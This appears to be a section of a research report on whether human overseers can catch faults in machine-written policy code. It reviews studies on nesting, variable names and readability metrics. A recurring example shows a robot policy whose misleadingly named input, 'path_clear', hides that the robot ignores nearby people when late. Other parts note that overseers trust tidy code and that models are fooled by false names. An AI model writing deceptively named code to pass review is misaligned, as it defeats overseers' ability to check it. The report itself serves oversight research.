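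The most relevant experiment so far comes from Lubo Argumedo's master's thesis, *Influencia del uso de recomendaciones de legibilidad en la facilidad de comprensión* (2019). Johnson and colleagues describe the same experiment in their study that asked participants whether code was correct. Lubo Argumedo wrote four versions of each of several short Java methods: correct with little nesting, correct with more nesting, and a faulty version of each. One method turned an exam mark into a letter grade, and another turned a body mass index into a weight category. These methods are quite like small policies, since they use conditions to assign one of a few outputs to each input.

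The 275 participants were mostly students, and 61 worked as professional developers. In the nesting test, each participant judged four methods, one of each kind, written for different problems. For each one, they read what it was supposed to do, studied the code, rated its readability, answered a multiple-choice question about it, rated their confidence and said whether the code was correct.

The next table gives the effect of reducing nesting as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

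| Measure | Effect of less nesting (d) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of readability | 1.10 | below 0.0001 |
| Reading time | −0.48 | below 0.0001 |
| Confidence | 0.45 | below 0.0001 |
| Multiple-choice question about the code | 0.12 | 0.0495 |
| Verdict on whether the code was correct | 0.07 | 0.26 |

People thought the less nested code was far more readable, read it faster and felt more confident that they understood it. But they were hardly any better at judging whether it was correct. Lubo Argumedo writes in the abstract that less nesting seems to improve the ability to find bugs, but his figures do not support this.

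The results do not rule out a modest benefit either. With roughly a thousand verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for d is about −0.05 to 0.19. For yes/no answers, the upper end means an improvement of at most about 10 percentage points. d also combines verdicts on correct and faulty methods. If nesting made people more suspicious, they would reject more of both, and overall accuracy might not change.

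Whether the method was correct had a much larger effect. Participants gave the right verdict far more often for correct methods than for faulty ones (d = 0.70), which suggests that they tended to accept code unless they noticed something wrong. An overseer with the same habit would approve faulty policies, and the extra confidence people get from tidy code could make this more likely.

In the experiment, the less nested methods were also about six lines shorter on average, so the faster reading may be due partly to length. Participants could not look at the code again after saying they understood it, whereas an overseer normally can. The methods were very short, so the results may not apply to something like the 340-line rock-paper-scissors program of Hennes and colleagues.

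Opinions about length are also inconsistent. Ribeiro and Travassos (2018), in *Attributes Influencing the Reading and Comprehension of Source Code*, reviewed earlier research and found contradictory results on whether longer code is harder to read or understand. They then asked 38 undergraduates to compare pieces of Python. Overall, the students considered the longer versions easier to understand. But when they judged readability, less experienced students preferred more lines and more experienced students preferred fewer. Ribeiro and Travassos suggest that novices want code spelled out, while experts appreciate compactness. The students rated the code but were not tested on their understanding of it, and the results on nesting show that ratings and measured understanding can differ widely.

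### Does slower reading mean more missed faults?

Reading time is easy to measure, but using it to predict how many faults people will miss requires two assumptions. The first is that code that slows people down also causes them to misunderstand it, and the second is that misunderstanding it causes them to miss faults.

The evidence for the first part is mixed. In the 2024 indentation experiment, people both became slower and made more errors. But across all 40 pieces of code that Ajami and colleagues used, the correlation between average time and error rate was only 0.35, though it was 0.61 among the 11 versions of the test with three ranges. The loops with unusual limits from the previous section took no longer than normal ones (15.0 seconds against 15.5), but people answered 39% of them wrong, compared with 23% for normal loops.

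Two other loops suggest that difficulty can even make people more careful. One calculated the limits of each range with arithmetic, and the other looked them up in a list. People took longer over the arithmetic (about 46 seconds against 33) but made fewer mistakes (33% against 45%). Ajami and colleagues suspect that participants took more care with the arithmetic because they recognised it as hard, while the list looked easy. This explanation is plausible but not established, since each loop had only 40 answers and neither difference was statistically significant.

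There is less evidence about missed faults. Morzeck and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which Albayrak and Davenport asked 88 first-year students to look for six faults in about 100 lines of Java. Students found 25% fewer faults when the code also had indentation errors, a small effect that accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the results. In 1976, Shneiderman and McKay had people find and repair bugs in a Pascal program and detected no significant effect of indentation. Neither study found an effect close to the 179% increase in reading time, though the tasks and programs were too different for a direct comparison.

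Slow reading is most likely to matter when an overseer has limited time. At the average speeds Morzeck and colleagues measured, someone with ten minutes could work out about 12 outputs from indented code but only 4 from unindented code. An overseer who reads slowly and checks a policy one state at a time will cover fewer states and probably miss more faults. But if overseers approve a policy because each rule looks sensible, reading faster may not stop them from approving a faulty one.

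### Limits on size and depth

Some designers of policy programs set a maximum size or depth, hoping to keep the programs checkable, and there are reasonable arguments for doing so. People made more mistakes when Ajami and colleagues increased the number of ranges, at least from two to three. A search program can enforce a limit automatically. And if a policy is small enough, an overseer can check every state instead of relying on noticing the right one.

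Choosing what to limit is difficult. None of these experiments identified a depth or length at which people begin to miss many more faults, so a limit such as five nested if-statements is a guess. A programmer or a search program can also meet a depth limit without making the logic simpler. Ajami and colleagues, for example, used fixed rules to turn nested if-statements into one long condition and back. A maximum depth of three would exclude the nested version of the warehouse robot's policy and allow the flat one, in which the danger to people is harder to see.

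A limit on lines has the same weakness, because a weighted sum of twenty sensor readings fits on one line. Shrinking the program can also change what the policy does. The lunar-lander tree that Ringer and Tokic pruned earned less reward afterwards, so its overseer would be checking a different and worse policy.

Limiting the number of inputs makes more sense for policies with yes/no inputs. Six inputs give 64 states however the code is written, and an overseer could check all of them in a table. This does not work for numerical inputs such as the thickness of a slab, which can take far too many values to list.

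For small policies with yes/no inputs, designers could also change what the overseer sees without changing the code. A computer can convert the flat robot policy into the nested one, or into a table of states, without changing any of its actions. It could put the condition that matters most to the intent outermost, as the nested version does with the condition about people. An experiment would have to establish whether overseers would then catch more faults.

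## Names of variables and functions

Rearranging the robot's rules may make its fault easier for an overseer to find, and changing a single name can make the fault harder to find, though neither edit changes how the robot acts. A programmer can replace an identifier (the name of a variable or function) throughout a program with any unused name without changing what the program does.

People read names for their meaning. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of reading code. In top-down reading, a person guesses the code's purpose from familiar features, known as beacons, and reads on with that guess in mind. In bottom-up reading, a person reads the statements one by one and works out the purpose from them. Names are among the most useful beacons. Anyone who sees a function called "find_nearest_charger" will have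 an idea of what it does before reading its code.

An uninformative name, such as "x", leaves the reader to work out what the variable holds. A misleading name suggests something false, which is potentially worse because an overseer may not realise that there is anything to work out.

### Renaming one of the robot's inputs

Suppose a programmer renames the input that records whether the warehouse robot's delivery is late, and changes nothing else:

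| Name of the input | Second rule | What an overseer would probably think |
|---|---|---|
| late | if person_near and not late: stop | The robot stops for people unless it is late |
| c | if person_near and not c: stop | Unclear without knowing what "c" is |
| path_clear | if person_near and not path_clear: stop | The robot stops for people who are in its way |

In all three versions, the input still records whether the delivery is late. The robot with the "path_clear" input therefore keeps driving near people whenever it is late, and it breaks the intent in the same 6 of 16 states as before. A strict overseer should reject it even when taking the name at face value, because the intent makes no exception for a clear path. But the new name makes the exception look like a sensible refinement, whereas "not late" makes it obvious that the policy puts punctuality ahead of safety.

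Asking the overseer to predict the robot's actions may not expose the problem. Suppose the battery is fine, a person is near, "path_clear" is true and the robot is carrying a parcel. The overseer can correctly predict that the robot will drive to the dock, and could predict its action in all 16 states, without knowing that it ignores people when it is late. Formal verification has the same weakness if the person who writes the property trusts the name. A computer can prove that the robot stops whenever the battery is fine, a person is near and "path_clear" is false, but the proof doesn't show whether the path is actually clear.

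The answer lies outside the four rules, in the code that gives the input its value:

```
path_clear = current_time > delivery_deadline
```

Anyone who reads this line will see the problem, but an overseer who believes the name has little reason to look for it. A name is in effect a claim by the programmer, and running the program does not test it. A misleading name may be an accident, as when a programmer reuses an old variable for a new purpose and forgets to rename it.

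### How much truthful names help

Several experiments have measured what readers gain from truthful, informative names. In *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory*, Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues (2007) recruited 128 programmers, from students to people with over forty years' experience. Each participant read up to 12 short functions that had no comments and whose own names were hidden. The variables were named with single letters, abbreviations or full words. After reading each function, participants described on a new screen what it did and rated their confidence. Two of the researchers then marked the descriptions from 0 to 5.

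| Names of variables | Average mark for the description | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Single letters | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| Abbreviations | 3.72 | 3.55 |
| Full words | 3.91 | 3.68 |

People did significantly better with abbreviations and words than with single letters, but the difference between abbreviations and words could be chance. The benefit also depended on the function. When the researchers analysed the 12 functions separately, only three showed a significant difference. For quicksort, a standard sorting method, people did as well with single letters, probably because they recognised the structure.

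One of the three was a function for finding prime numbers. The version with full words contained a variable called "isPrimeNumber", and descriptions of it scored 4.98 on average. Descriptions of the version with "isPriNum" averaged 4.48. A reader could earn full marks by noticing that one name and ignoring the rest of the code. If the function had a fault that made it miss some primes, the same description would presumably have earned the same mark. Describing a function's purpose is therefore a poor test of whether someone has checked the code.

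### Names and the search for faults

Fault-finding is a more demanding task, because a reader cannot locate a fault by repeating what the names suggest. In *Influence of Identifier Length and Semantics on the Comprehensibility of Source Code*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt gave this task to 72 professional C# developers. Each developer searched three 15-line functions for a fault in the logic. One function had words as names, one had three-letter abbreviations such as "cus" for "customer", and one had single letters.

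One of the functions should collect all the curly brackets in a piece of text. In plainer notation, the central part of the faulty version with single letters looks like this:

```
for each f in b:
    if c contains f:
        add f to c
return d
```

The list "c" holds the kinds of bracket to look for, and "d" should hold the brackets found. The function adds each match to the wrong list. With words (chosen for illustration) in place of the letters, the mistake is easier to see:

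```
for each character in text:
    if brackets contains character:
        add character to brackets
return matches
```

The name "matches" in the second version leads readers to expect the code to put something in that list, but it never does. Readers of the first version get no such hint until they have worked out what each list is for.

Developers typically took 85 seconds to find a fault in code that used words as names, 99 with abbreviations and 100 with letters. After adjusting for a few very slow answers, Hofmeister and colleagues put the advantage of words at about 20%. Abbreviations did no better than letters, which seems to contradict the earlier experiment, probably because the two teams abbreviated differently. Lawrie and colleagues used conventional forms such as "cnt" for "count" wherever they existed. Hofmeister and colleagues cut words to three letters, which can leave something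 that few people recognise. The C# developers were also all native German speakers, who may have found fragments of English words harder to complete.

In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, Schankin, Berger and colleagues (2018) tested whether longer names help more than single words. Their 88 participants, who included students and professionals, searched 27-line Java programs for faults. One program was the converter for names such as "word_count", whose shortcut Feitelson described. One version of it used mostly single-word names, such as "parts" and "lowercase", while the other used more specific names, such as "singleWordParts" and "lowercaseFirstLetter".

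Participants found faults in the logic about 30 seconds (14%) sooner with the longer names, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). The program showed them seven lines at a time, so the researchers could track how they moved through the code. Participants with longer names scrolled back and forth less often, possibly because they had less need to recheck what something meant.

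Schankin and colleagues also had people look for syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, which a reader can find without knowing what the code is for. Longer names made no significant difference to this task. That is good evidence that the names helped people understand the code, rather than just making it easier to scan.

The gain seemed to come mainly from more experienced programmers. Those with at least seven years of programming took 160 seconds with longer names and 208 with short ones, while the rest took 226 seconds with longer names and 238 with short ones. The researchers tested each group separately and warned that this could not establish a difference between the groups. But in the experiment by Lawrie and colleagues, uninformative names did more harm to people who were less comfortable with the programming languages. Both results could be true if novices need real words but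 only experienced readers can use the extra detail in longer names.

We can't tell from either fault-finding experiment whether good names make people less likely to miss a fault. Hofmeister and colleagues measured the time people needed to succeed. Schankin and colleagues excluded anyone who needed more than three attempts or ten minutes for a fault. Among the rest, longer names did not significantly change the number of failed attempts. Participants in both experiments also knew that there was a fault to find.

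The names in these experiments were also accurate. In the name converter, the faulty line calls "lowercaseFirstLetter" where the program needs a capital, so the name nearly reveals the fault. If the researchers had swapped the names of the two helper functions, the line would have called "capitalizeFirstLetter" and looked correct, while the program produced the same wrong output. To find the fault, a participant would have had to read the helper itself and notice that it changes the letter to lower case.

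### Why four experiments found no difference

*Fixing Faults in C and Java Source Code* (Scanniello, Risi and colleagues, 2017) found no benefit from full-word names over abbreviated ones. It reports four experiments with 84 students and 16 novice professionals. Each participant fixed faults in two sets of programs, one with full-word names and the other with abbreviated names. The programs were roughly 200 to 1,400 lines long, much longer than those in the other studies.

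The 100 participants took an average of 59 minutes to do the work with full words and 61 with abbreviations. The researchers scored success from 0 to 1 by combining the share of faults that people fixed with the share of their fixes that were correct. The average score was 0.69 with full words and 0.67 with abbreviations. Neither difference was statistically significant, even though participants in three of the four experiments agreed that abbreviations made the faults harder to fix.

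One explanation is that the abbreviations kept most of the information. When participants tried to write out the full names, an average of 77% to 95% of their answers were correct, depending on the experiment, although they left many names blank. The finding is therefore compatible with that of Lawrie and colleagues, who also found no clear difference between full words and good abbreviations. It does not suggest that meaningless names would have worked as well.

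Participants also received a report on the symptoms of each fault, such as an email address that lost its last few characters, and they could run and debug the program. Someone with that report can look for the code that handles email addresses and ignore most of the rest. An overseer approving a new policy has no such report, because nobody has found the fault yet, so the smaller experiments, in which people had to find the fault by reading, are probably a better guide to an overseer's work.

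A third possibility is that informative names encourage careless reading. Scanniello and colleagues watched six professional developers fix two real faults in a 6,000-line Java program. The three given full-word names relied heavily on skimming and guessing. The three given abbreviations worked more methodically and took no longer. Six people are too few to establish this, but the study suggests how good names could speed up reading without improving the result. Someone reading only to approve a policy may be even more inclined to skim, because nothing visibly fails if they miss something.

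### Misleading names

There is less evidence about false names. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which misleading beacons gave programmers a wrong first impression of the code. Nguyen and colleagues measured how false names affected predictions. Their experiment was about obfuscation, which means making code harder to understand without changing what it does, usually to protect it from copying.

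Nguyen and colleagues had 50 computer science undergraduates each predict the output of 12 short functions, which gave 600 answers. The functions came from a set of 20, half in Python and half in JavaScript, and each had five versions. The first kept the original variable names, the second replaced them with meaningless names, and the third used misleading names. The fourth altered the control flow (the order in which the program's steps run and how the code expresses it), for example by hiding a simple comparison inside a separate function. The fifth combined meaningless names with altered control flow.

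| Version | Correct answers | JavaScript only | Python only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5% | 43% | 38% |
| Meaningless names | 38.7% | 21% | 53% |
| Misleading names | 38.0% | 26% | 50% |
| Altered control flow | 34.1% | 26% | 43% |
| Meaningless names and altered control flow | 31.1% | 16% | 48% |

Overall, accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points with meaningless names, 2.4 with misleading names, 6.3 with altered control flow and 9.4 with the combination. Names may matter more than the small overall drops indicate, because the overall figures combine opposite results. With misleading names, accuracy fell by 17 points in JavaScript but rose by 12 in Python. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names led students to make wrong assumptions, and that students traced the code more carefully without them. The functions and the obfuscation software also differed between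 the two languages, so the language itself may not explain the opposite results.

Chance could also account for much of this. Even for the largest overall drop, a simple test on the totals gives a p-value of about 0.12. The same test gives about 0.04 for misleading names in JavaScript and 0.16 for the rise in Python. Nguyen and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Ceccato and colleagues, which found that renaming could be more effective than some more complex kinds of obfuscation. The order in the table is therefore not a reliable ranking of what makes code hard to read.

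The design probably made names look less important than they are. In every version except the one with misleading names, the researchers replaced the function's name with a neutral one such as "myFunct", so students reading the "original" code lacked what is often its most informative name. Students could also work out the right output without relying on names, because each function was self-contained and could be traced whatever its variables were called. An overseer of the robot, however, cannot learn what "path_clear" means by tracing the robot's rules.

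The misleading names were also not very deceptive. The researchers drew them at random from other people's code, taking all the names within a function from the same subject area. A function that computes a Fibonacci-like sequence became "smoothArea", and its input "n" became "_lastNSecs". These names fit so badly that a reader may soon stop trusting them. Somebody who wanted to hide a fault would choose a name that suits the surrounding code, as "path_clear" does. The experiment did not test such names, which would probably do more harm.

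The answer times fit the idea that false names mislead people who read quickly. With misleading names, correct answers generally took longer than wrong ones in both languages, whereas in most other versions they took less time. Experience may also have helped, since Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, divided the same students by experience and found opposite effects. Among the most experienced, accuracy rose from 40% on the original code to 56% with misleading names, while among beginners it fell from 34% to 26%. Nguyen and colleagues think that the mismatch made experienced students suspicious enough to check the code. That is plausible, but each figure comes from only a few dozen answers, and a well-chosen false name would not arouse the same suspicion.

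### Whether language models make the same mistake

An overseer might ask a language model to explain a policy or look for faults in it. This second opinion would be less useful if the model relied on the names in the code rather than on what the code does, because a misleading name could then lead the model to the same mistake as the overseer.

Le and colleagues gave the students' 20 functions to seven small open models. The best of them, a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, predicted 64% of the outputs correctly with either original or meaningless names. With misleading names it got 52% right, which was worse than its 57% with altered control flow. The second-best model showed a similar pattern, falling from 45% to 34% with misleading names. The other five got fewer than one in six answers right even on the original code, so we can learn little about names from their results.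 None of the models improved with misleading names the way the most experienced students did.

A model's accuracy may fall because it relied on the false names or because the code was unfamiliar. To tell which, Shen and colleagues took the false names from a second piece of code, then had models choose between a description of the code they were shown and a description of the code that had supplied the names.

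| Model | Original names | Neutral placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 93% | 81% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99% | 99% | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 99% | 76% |

The last three models did just as well with placeholders such as "var0", so they could identify the code without informative names. When the names were misleading, they chose at least a fifth of the time the description that matched the names. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo had to finish a function that calculated the average distance of some numbers from their mean. When the function was called "even_odd_count", the model wrote code that counted even and odd numbers instead.

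Shen and colleagues told the models that the names might be false and had them replace the names with neutral ones before summarizing the code. Several models then wrote better summaries, but none did as well as it had with the original names.

False names had little effect when the surrounding code showed what type of data a variable held, such as a number or a piece of text. When the researchers asked models to identify the type in such cases, changing the variable's name altered accuracy by about three percentage points at most, and sometimes improved it. By contrast, nothing in the robot policy's four rules shows what "path_clear" records, so a model that sees only those rules has no more to go on than the overseer.

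These models are all small or old, so the results do not show how the best models of late 2026 would perform. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed obfuscated code. An overseer who asks a model to tidy up a policy may therefore get back a more readable program that still contains the false name.

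### Checking what a name refers to

How an overseer can check a name depends on where the variable gets its value. The robot's inputs come from outside the policy, so somebody has to compare each name with the code or sensor that produces the value. Many policies for the same robot will share those inputs, so an engineer could check the names once and then lock them. A search program that can use only a fixed list of inputs already has this protection, provided the list is accurate.

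A language model that writes a policy as ordinary code can invent new variables and helper functions each time. The program's code shows what each name stands for, but the overseer has to read it to find out. If a rule calls a function named "is_safe_to_move", the overseer needs to know what that function checks. Approving the rule because it sounds safe would mean trusting the model's choice of name without checking it.

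Replacing every name with a neutral label would remove misleading names, but also helpful ones. It may be better to keep each name and show next to it the line of code that sets its value. In the robot's case, the overseer would see "path_clear" beside a comparison between the current time and the delivery deadline. A tool should copy that line from the program, because an explanation written by the policy's author could be as misleading as the name.

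## Whether readability metrics predict understanding

Experiments on nesting and names need dozens of participants, so nobody could run one for every new policy. But a computer can count a program's lines, conditions and names almost instantly. Researchers and software companies have combined such counts into metrics, scores meant to show how hard code is to read or understand. If a metric worked, an engineer could reject hard-to-check policies before an overseer spent time on them, and a search program could favour policies with good scores.

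A metric is valid if its scores track what it is supposed to measure. Researchers test this by comparing the scores with people's opinions, such as ratings of readability, or with their performance, such as how quickly and accurately they predict an output. A metric can match people's opinions but still predict their performance poorly. When Lubo Argumedo reduced the nesting in short Java methods, people rated the methods far more readable but were hardly any better at judging whether the code was correct. A metric based on nesting would have predicted the readability ratings well but been a poor predictor of how accurately people judged correctness.

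### How the scores are calculated

Thomas McCabe introduced cyclomatic complexity in 1976. It treats a program as a network of points, one for each condition or action, joined by arrows that show what can run next. The score is E − N + 2, where E is the number of arrows and N is the number of points. The flat version of the warehouse robot's policy has three conditions, four actions and a common end point, which makes 8 points. Two arrows leave each condition and one leaves each action, which makes 10 arrows and a score of 10 − 8 + 2 = 4. The nested version has 14 points and 19 arrows and scores 7. For programs like these, the score is always the number of if-statements plus one, although some tools also count each "and" or "or".

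Nesting doesn't affect this score, which is partly why the software company SonarSource introduced Cognitive Complexity in 2017. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) describes the metric's three rules. Shorthand that condenses several statements into one adds nothing to the score. Anything that interrupts reading from top to bottom, such as an if-statement, a loop or a run of "and"s, adds 1. An if-statement or loop inside another adds a further 1 for each level of nesting, so a loop that contains an if-statement scores 1 + 2 = 3. An "else" adds 1 at any depth.

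The flat robot policy scores 4, from three if-statements and one "and". These are the increments for the first 11 lines of the nested version, which cover the states with a person nearby:

```
if person_near:                 +1
    if battery_low:             +2
        return "charger"
    else:                       +1
        if late:                +3
            if carrying:        +4
                return "dock"
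            else:               +1
                return "shelf"
        else:                   +1
            return "stop"
```

They add up to 13, and the remaining eight lines add another 8. Python programmers can also merge an "else" and the "if" inside it into a single "elif", which adds only 1 at any depth. Doing this wherever possible leaves the logic unchanged but reduces the score from 21 to 12:

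| Metric | Flat | Nested | Nested, with "elif" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Cognitive Complexity | 4 | 21 | 12 |

SonarSource suggests rewriting Java methods that score above 15. The nested version exceeds that limit, but merging a few keywords brings it within the limit. The flat version scores far better on both metrics, although an overseer would probably find it harder to tell from that version that the robot can move while a person is near.

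Buse and Weimer instead trained a metric on people's ratings. According to *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2026), 121 computer science students each rated the same 100 Java snippets for readability on a scale from 1 to 5. The snippets were 5 to 13 lines long, and Buse and Weimer deliberately avoided complicated algorithms and code that depended on its surroundings.

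A program then measured simple features of each piece of code, such as the number of comments, blank lines, brackets, loops and comparisons, and the average and maximum length of lines and names. A learning algorithm used these measurements to find which combinations of features separated the code that people found readable from the rest. The resulting model measures the same features in new code and classifies it as readable or not. Nobody can work out by hand how it would classify the robot's code, because the algorithm learned the weight of each feature from the students' ratings.

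### Agreement with opinions

Buse and Weimer showed that a model can estimate how readable people will find code. Other researchers later improved on their model with better features, including some based on the words in names and comments. But the students only rated the code and did not have to show that they understood it, so the model's accuracy reflects how well it predicts their opinions.

SonarSource's first evaluation of Cognitive Complexity also relied on what developers thought of the metric. The company looked at 22 open-source projects and counted a team as accepting the metric if it fixed the code SonarSource's tool had flagged. The acceptance rate was 77%, and the company argued that developers' response was the most important measure of success. Muñoz Barón and colleagues point out that this did not show whether the metric captures understanding.

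Independent studies have found weaker agreement. In *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability*, Esposito, Janes and colleagues (2023) asked 216 developers with one to four years of experience to rate how easy 12 Java classes (units of code that group related methods) were to understand. Ratings fell as complexity scores rose, with a correlation of −0.38 for cyclomatic complexity and −0.33 for Cognitive Complexity, so cyclomatic complexity did at least as well as the newer metric designed to replace it. Developers mostly agreed that classes with low scores were easy, but their opinions of classes with high scores varied widely. *On the accuracy of code complexity metrics* reports that both metrics differ considerably from programmers' sense of complexity, and that code with a higher score often doesn't seem more complex to them.

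### Agreement with performance

Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, tested metrics against what readers understood. Fifty students and 13 professional developers each read up to eight methods from a set of 50 Java methods drawn from ten open-source projects. For each method, participants said whether they understood it, and those who said yes answered three questions about it. The researchers also recorded how long participants spent reading.

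They compared these results with 121 metrics. 105 came from the code (including its length, cyclomatic complexity and predicted readability), 11 from the documentation and 5 from the reader's background. None correlated significantly with claimed understanding or correct answers. The strongest correlations with ratings and reading time were only about 0.1 in size.

Scalabrino and colleagues give an example of readable code that can be hard to understand. Four short lines from a phone app fetch a cookie (a small piece of data that a website stores) for a web address and attach it to a request. The names are clear, and the code would score well on every readability metric they know of. But someone who has not used the function that fetches the cookie may not know whether it can fail, return nothing or have side effects. A short policy has the same problem when it calls a helper function or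 when an action's effect depends on a simulator, as in the rolling mill.

The study is better evidence against strong relationships than against weak ones, because each method had only eight or nine readers. If half of all possible readers would understand a method, the share who understood it in a group of nine would typically differ from half by about 17 percentage points, which could easily hide a modest effect. Trockman and colleagues later reanalysed an earlier version of the data and found that combinations of metrics had a small but significant correlation with understanding.

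Muñoz Barón and colleagues had more data because they pooled ten earlier studies, including this one. Together, the studies had about 24,000 measurements of 427 pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers calculated its Cognitive Complexity and compared it with the average result from readers:

| Measure | Studies | Pieces of code | Pooled correlation | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
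| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Rating of how easy the code is to understand | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Slowness and errors combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |

The correlation with time is fairly strong. A straight-line relationship between the metric and time accounts for about 29% of the variation in time (the correlation squared). The equivalent figure for correct answers is less than 2%, and in at least one study people did better on code with higher scores. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people spend longer on difficult code, which keeps their answers about as accurate. If they are right, the metric mainly predicts how much time an overseer will need, and an overseer who does not take that time may be less accurate.

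Length may also partly explain the result for time, because longer code takes longer to read and usually contains more conditions. Muñoz Barón and colleagues did not check whether Cognitive Complexity predicts time better than simpler metrics. According to Esposito and colleagues, Lavazza and colleagues later made that comparison and found that no metric was clearly better.

Only one of the ten studies, the experiment by Hofmeister and colleagues on names in C#, asked people to find faults. It supplied just six pieces of code and recorded only how long people took. The pooled results therefore come almost entirely from people predicting outputs, answering questions and giving ratings.

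In *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, Peitek, Apel and colleagues (2021) investigated whether complexity metrics reflect how hard code is to understand. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow to show which areas of the brain are active. De Silva and colleagues cite the study as evidence that cyclomatic complexity is an ineffective measure of how hard code is to understand.

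In an earlier imaging study from the same group, one of the ten in the pooled analysis, 16 students read 12 pieces of code. Higher cyclomatic complexity went with less concentration. For Cognitive Complexity, the average correlation across three brain areas was zero. Twelve pieces of code are too few for a firm conclusion, and the researchers did not choose them to test metrics.

### Readers who wrongly think they understand

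The data from Scalabrino and colleagues also show how far an overseer can trust a feeling of having understood. Scalabrino and colleagues report 444 evaluations, and the version of the data that De Silva and colleagues reused has 440. In 304 of these, the reader claimed to understand the method and went on to the three questions. The counts that De Silva and colleagues give imply these results:

| Correct answers | Evaluations in which the reader claimed to understand | Share |
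|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 6% |
| 1 | 72 | 24% |
| 2 | 138 | 45% |
| 3 | 77 | 25% |

Readers who said they understood the method got at least one question wrong in 227 of the 304 evaluations, or three quarters, and at least two wrong in 89. De Silva and colleagues call this "deceptiveness" and treat it as a property of the code, because some methods produce more false confidence than others. For 22 of the 50 methods, about half or more of all readers claimed to understand the code but missed at least one question.

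The share of confident overseers who are wrong about a policy may not be three quarters, because the methods averaged about 38 lines and came from large projects that participants were seeing for the first time. A reader could follow a method's logic and still miss a question about something outside it. Those who said they did not understand never answered the questions, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done. Still, all 227 would have passed an approval form that asked only "Do you understand this policy?", and a false belief about one part of a policy may be enough to hide a fault.

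### Comparing two pieces of code

Earlier models did badly at predicting absolute comprehensibility, such as how many questions people would answer correctly about one piece of code. De Silva and colleagues suspected that this task was too hard and proposed predicting relative comprehensibility instead, which means judging which of two pieces is easier to understand or whether they are about equal. A model then needs to predict only the direction of the difference.

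They tested both tasks on the data from Scalabrino and colleagues and from Buse and Weimer. They trained eight types of model on 84 features of the code and tested each one on code it had not seen in training. They compared the models with two crude baselines, one that always gave the most common answer and one that guessed at random in proportion to each answer's frequency.

Only 48% of the models that scored single pieces of code beat the better baseline, compared with 96.8% of the models that compared two pieces. One of the best types of comparison model was right about roughly eight or nine pairs out of ten. Results were less consistent when the models predicted which piece a particular person would find easier. This fits the finding of Esposito and colleagues that developers often disagree about complex code.

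The accuracy on pairs is surprisingly high given how noisy the data are. One measure was the share of readers who answered all three questions correctly. On this measure, about a third of the pairs differed by roughly one reader in nine, so chance must have decided the order in many of them, which no model should be able to predict. Yet the best model scored 0.93 out of 1. The reason for the high score is not obvious, because De Silva and colleagues took care to keep the training and testing code separate. All the pairs for this measure came from the same 50 methods, and a test on new methods with new readers would show whether the model is as accurate beyond them.

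If it does, comparisons could help with some practical decisions. A designer choosing between flat and nested forms of the robot's policy needs to know only which is easier. In a survey by De Silva and colleagues, 21 of 38 software practitioners preferred relative predictions for refactoring (rewriting code without changing what it does), and 6 preferred absolute ones. Some of the trained models could also predict which of two methods would produce less false confidence, which matters more to an overseer than which one looks easier.

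Language models did badly at identifying which code gives readers less false confidence. De Silva and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off, and the older Qwen2.5-Coder which of two methods was easier to understand. Both did better than the baseline at picking the method that more people said they understood, but worse than the baseline at picking the less deceptive method, meaning the one with less false confidence. In the 1,462 pairs where these two criteria pointed to different methods, the models picked the more deceptive one about 70% of the time. This is partly because the question asked about ease and did not mention deceptiveness. A newer model that reasons about the code may do better. Still, an overseer who asks a language model whether a policy is easy to understand may get an answer based on how easy it looks.

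Language models do not reliably reproduce people's opinions of code either. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced programmers chose between pairs of Python programs that solved the same problem. Models' ratings differed notably from the programmers'.

### Signals from other software

Line and name counts don't measure how a program behaves, so researchers have looked for signals in tools that analyse code more deeply, such as those used for formal verification. These tools sometimes warn about an error that cannot happen, because the code is too convoluted for them to rule it out. Across 211 Java methods, Feldman and colleagues found a small correlation (0.23) between the number of these false warnings and how hard people found the code.

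In *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction*, De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026) then added the number of warnings to models that already used the usual features. They tested 30 combinations of model type and measure of understanding. At most 13 improved, and most of those gains were small enough to be due to chance. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation, and simpler features of the code may already have captured much of that.

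Another possible signal is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts each symbol in a piece of code from what comes before it. An earlier study used eye tracking and recordings of brain activity and found that readers tend to be confused at symbols with high perplexity. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether perplexity also shows how hard a whole piece of code is to understand.

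For the 50 methods from Scalabrino and colleagues, the correlation between perplexity and difficulty was 0.18, or 0.23 when the researchers used the most surprising symbols instead of the whole method. Neither correlation was statistically significant. The researchers also examined 171 changes that reviewers had requested to make code easier to understand. The original version had the higher perplexity in only 47% of cases, which is no better than chance.

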